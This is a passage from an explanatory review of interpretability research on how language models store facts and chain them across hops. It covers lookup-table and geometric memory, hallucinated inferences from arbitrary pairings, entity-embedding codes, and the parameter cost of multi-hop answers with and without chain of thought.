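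The form of storage also depends on the training settings. On a small circle of nodes, large initial embeddings and a low learning rate produced a pure lookup table. A higher learning rate, stronger weight decay or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) made the storage more geometric. The transformer's arrangement was less tidy than Node2Vec's, which suggests that the two forms can coexist, with part of the transformer's memory still a table.

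Adding a link from every node to itself made the geometry tidier. Without these links, training penalises a node for resembling itself, which pushes neighbours apart and pulls together nodes that are two links apart. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this may be why statements that map an entity to itself, as in the identity bridge, improve two-hop reasoning.

### Links that aren't true

A memory that fills in missing links between facts can also fill in false ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on facts about invented people. They gave the models two facts about some people, for example that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. For others, they gave only the first, for example that Raul lives in Paris, and tested whether the models would infer the second. Raul probably does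 speak French, but in other versions the two facts were unrelated, such as a person's country and the programming language they use.

The researchers scored the models as Feng and colleagues did, by the rank of the right answer among ten candidates, where 0 is best. For cities and their real languages, the right answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13. For the four arbitrary pairings, the answer that fitted the pattern had an average rank between 0.15 and 4.55. A model that had learned only what kind of answer to give would average 2, and 17 of the 20 results were better than that. Four examples per pairing could be enough for a model to learn the pattern, whether or not the pattern made sense.

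Huang and colleagues trace this to the way attention stores its weights. An attention layer multiplies its input by two matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix. Theorists often merge them into one, since the merged version can represent the same functions. The researchers proved that training treats the two versions differently:

- With separate matrices, training favours a small nuclear norm, as in the analysis of the identity bridge. This makes the rows for people who live in the same city alike, so Raul inherits French from Alice.
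- With a merged matrix, training favours a small sum of squared entries. The cheapest value for an entry that no example requires is zero, so Raul's row contains nothing about languages.

For a person whose language the model never saw, let the margin be the score of the expected language minus the highest wrong score. Training examples have a margin of at least 1. For the unseen languages, the merged version has a margin of 0 against every other language, while the version with separate matrices has a margin of at least

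√(people with both facts / people with only the first)

up to a maximum of 1. With one complete example for every three incomplete ones, this is 0.58. It stays above zero as long as there is any complete example, which would explain why a few are enough. In a small test with 80 people, both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices inferred the missing facts.

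The result matters for some of the theory of chaining because Zhu and colleagues proved their intransitivity theorem for a network with a single merged table of scores. The theorem may therefore understate what a network with separate matrices would infer. But the bias towards a small nuclear norm doesn't solve the memorisation puzzle, because it determines how a network fills in missing entries, and a network trained on every link in a graph has none. For this reason, Noroozizadeh and colleagues think the bias doesn't sufficiently explain their results.

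The model also isn't chaining facts when it infers Raul's language. It doesn't need a separate fact that Parisians speak French, because it learns the pattern from people who live in Paris and speak French. This works when many people share a city, but it wouldn't help with Yoko Ono's birthplace if John Lennon were the only person married to her.

### Keeping an entity's facts in its embedding

Ravfogel and colleagues analyse a form of geometric storage that works for arbitrary facts. In their construction, an entity's embedding contains a short code for each answer about that entity. John Lennon's embedding would have one block for his spouse, which holds a code for Yoko Ono, and another for his birthplace, which holds a code for Liverpool. When the question mentions "spouse", the MLP, which stores no facts about Lennon, lets the spouse block through and suppresses the others.

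For N entities and R relations, this takes embeddings of about R log N numbers each and a similarly narrow MLP. The total number of parameters is about the same as for a lookup table, but the embeddings store the facts instead of the layers, so looking up the embedding for an entity's name retrieves all of its facts at once.

Small transformers learned a version of this. The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 entities, in which each relation paired every entity with exactly one other. With 16 relations, the models needed embeddings with 128 dimensions to learn everything. If the embeddings were frozen at random values, they needed 512. (Freezing therefore costs capacity as well as geometry, which makes it harder to interpret why networks with frozen embeddings failed the path-star task.)

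The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the facts after training. They froze the layers, invented new facts and calculated embeddings that would encode them. The models answered many questions about the new facts without further training. An MLP that worked as a lookup table would still have given the old answers or none.

The models' mistakes also fit this account. A model with only 48 dimensions answered 59% of the questions correctly, and 84% of its errors were correct answers to a different question about the same entity, such as giving Lennon's birthplace when asked for his spouse. Less than 0.4% of random errors would have fit this pattern. In a model with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was 39%.

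### What a second hop costs

The embedding for "Imagine" can contain a code that identifies John Lennon but doesn't include facts about him, such as his marriage to Yoko Ono. To retrieve that fact, the model has to map the code to the contents of Lennon's own embedding.

Ravfogel and colleagues compare three solutions for questions with k hops. Leaving out constant factors, they need:

| | Layers | Numbers per embedding | Width of each MLP |
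|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the MLPs | k | k + log N + log R | N × R |
| All answers in the embeddings | k | Rᵏ log N + k | Rᵏ log N |
| Chain of thought | 1 | R log N + k | R log N |

The first is the lookup table with a copy of the facts for each hop. In the second, the embedding for "Imagine" contains the answer to every k-hop question about the song, and each layer discards the answers that don't match the next relation. With a million entities and 100 relations, each embedding needs about 2,000 numbers for one hop, 200,000 for two and 20 million for three.

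Chain of thought avoids the choice because writing the name "John Lennon" brings in the embedding that contains his facts. Every hop then needs the same resources as the first. DiscoLoop feeds the embedding of its best guess into the next loop, so it could in principle fetch a bridge entity's facts this way without writing anything.

The researchers also proved a lower bound for models that answer directly. If W is the number of bits in the layers and D the number of bits in one embedding, then

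W + (N + R)D ≥ (R − 1)N log₂(N/e)

where e is about 2.72. In other words, the layers and the embeddings together must have room for the facts. A second part of the bound says that the layers must hold additional information if an embedding is too small for all of its entity's k-hop answers. But this part applies only if there are at least 2R²ᵏ entities. With 100 relations and two hops, that is 200 million, so it does not rule out a cheaper solution in a world of a million entities.

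In experiments with 2,048 entities, one-layer models with learned embeddings answered nearly all questions of up to four hops correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops and relations grew. This agrees with the theory but doesn't test it closely, because the constructions for direct answers use one layer per hop and these models had only one. They may have failed because they had too few layers, rather than because their embeddings were too small.

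### Could a map help with spouses and birthplaces?

In the path-star task, closeness is enough to identify the first node, because there is only one kind of link and only one candidate lies on the same path as the leaf. The answer to a two-hop question about a person also depends on which relations the question uses and in what order. In a world with 10 relations, each entity has 100 two-hop questions, and all of their answers are two links away. For example, "the mother of the spouse of John Lennon" and "the spouse of the mother of John Lennon" have answers at the same distance from him. A map could narrow the search to people near Lennon, but another mechanism would have to use the relations to choose between them.

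Arbitrary facts also make a poor map, because almost every entity is close to every other. If 1,000 entities each have 10 random links, each entity has 1,000 three-hop paths leading from it, as many as there are entities. The path-star graph, by contrast, keeps its 10,000 paths separate. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also tried a harder graph in which every path keeps branching. Their transformer did better than chance, but it did much worse when the test branches shared nothing with the training branches.

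Real facts fall somewhere in between. Spouses tend to come from the same period and often share a country or profession. A model could place "Imagine", Lennon and Ono near one another because of many separate facts, and then answer the combined question without retrieving Lennon. This would be an unusual shortcut because it requires no text that mentions both the song and Ono, so the document search behind the SOCRATES dataset would miss it. It might explain some cases where Khandelwal and Pavlick found correct answers without a readable bridge. It is a less natural explanation for questions whose bridge is a country, which models chain best, because that bridge is often readable.

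There is some evidence that pretrained models keep facts in an entity's vector. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an answer from the vector at the end of the subject's name. On facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata that the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer. These tests all concerned single facts, and the signal was strongest about three-quarters of the way through the layers, which is late for a second hop to use it. The relations for people in their main dataset were also the easy ones, such as gender, religion and country of birth, after they dropped parents and spouses from their initial list.

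The lookup table is still a good model of facts that don't depend on one another, as Noroozizadeh and colleagues acknowledge, and theorists continue to use it. *Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026), for example, uses the recall task of Nichani and colleagues to compare training methods. A map becomes useful when facts form a larger structure, but retrieval from it is less exact, and editing one fact may disturb others that help determine the same entity's position.

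Balesni and colleagues' invented families directly test whether fine-tuning builds such a map. Russ, his spouse Hay and her birthplace Showing form a short path, much like a branch of the path-star graph. If the model had stored these facts geometrically, Showing should have become more likely as an answer about Russ than the birthplaces of other people's spouses. It did not, so the model does not seem to have placed Russ and Showing close together.

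However, Llama 3 8B was trained on the data for only one pass, whereas the path-star models typically needed a couple of thousand passes before their accuracy rose. Direction also mattered on the large path-star graphs, where a transformer trained on the links only from the root outwards did poorly, and one trained on them only in reverse failed to find the path from the root. On small graphs, models developed a geometry even when trained in one direction, so the missing direction may have affected retrieval more than storage. Researchers could repeat the experiment with Russ and Hay using many more passes and stating each fact in both directions. If Showing then became more likely without Hay becoming readable inside the model, that would be good evidence for a map.
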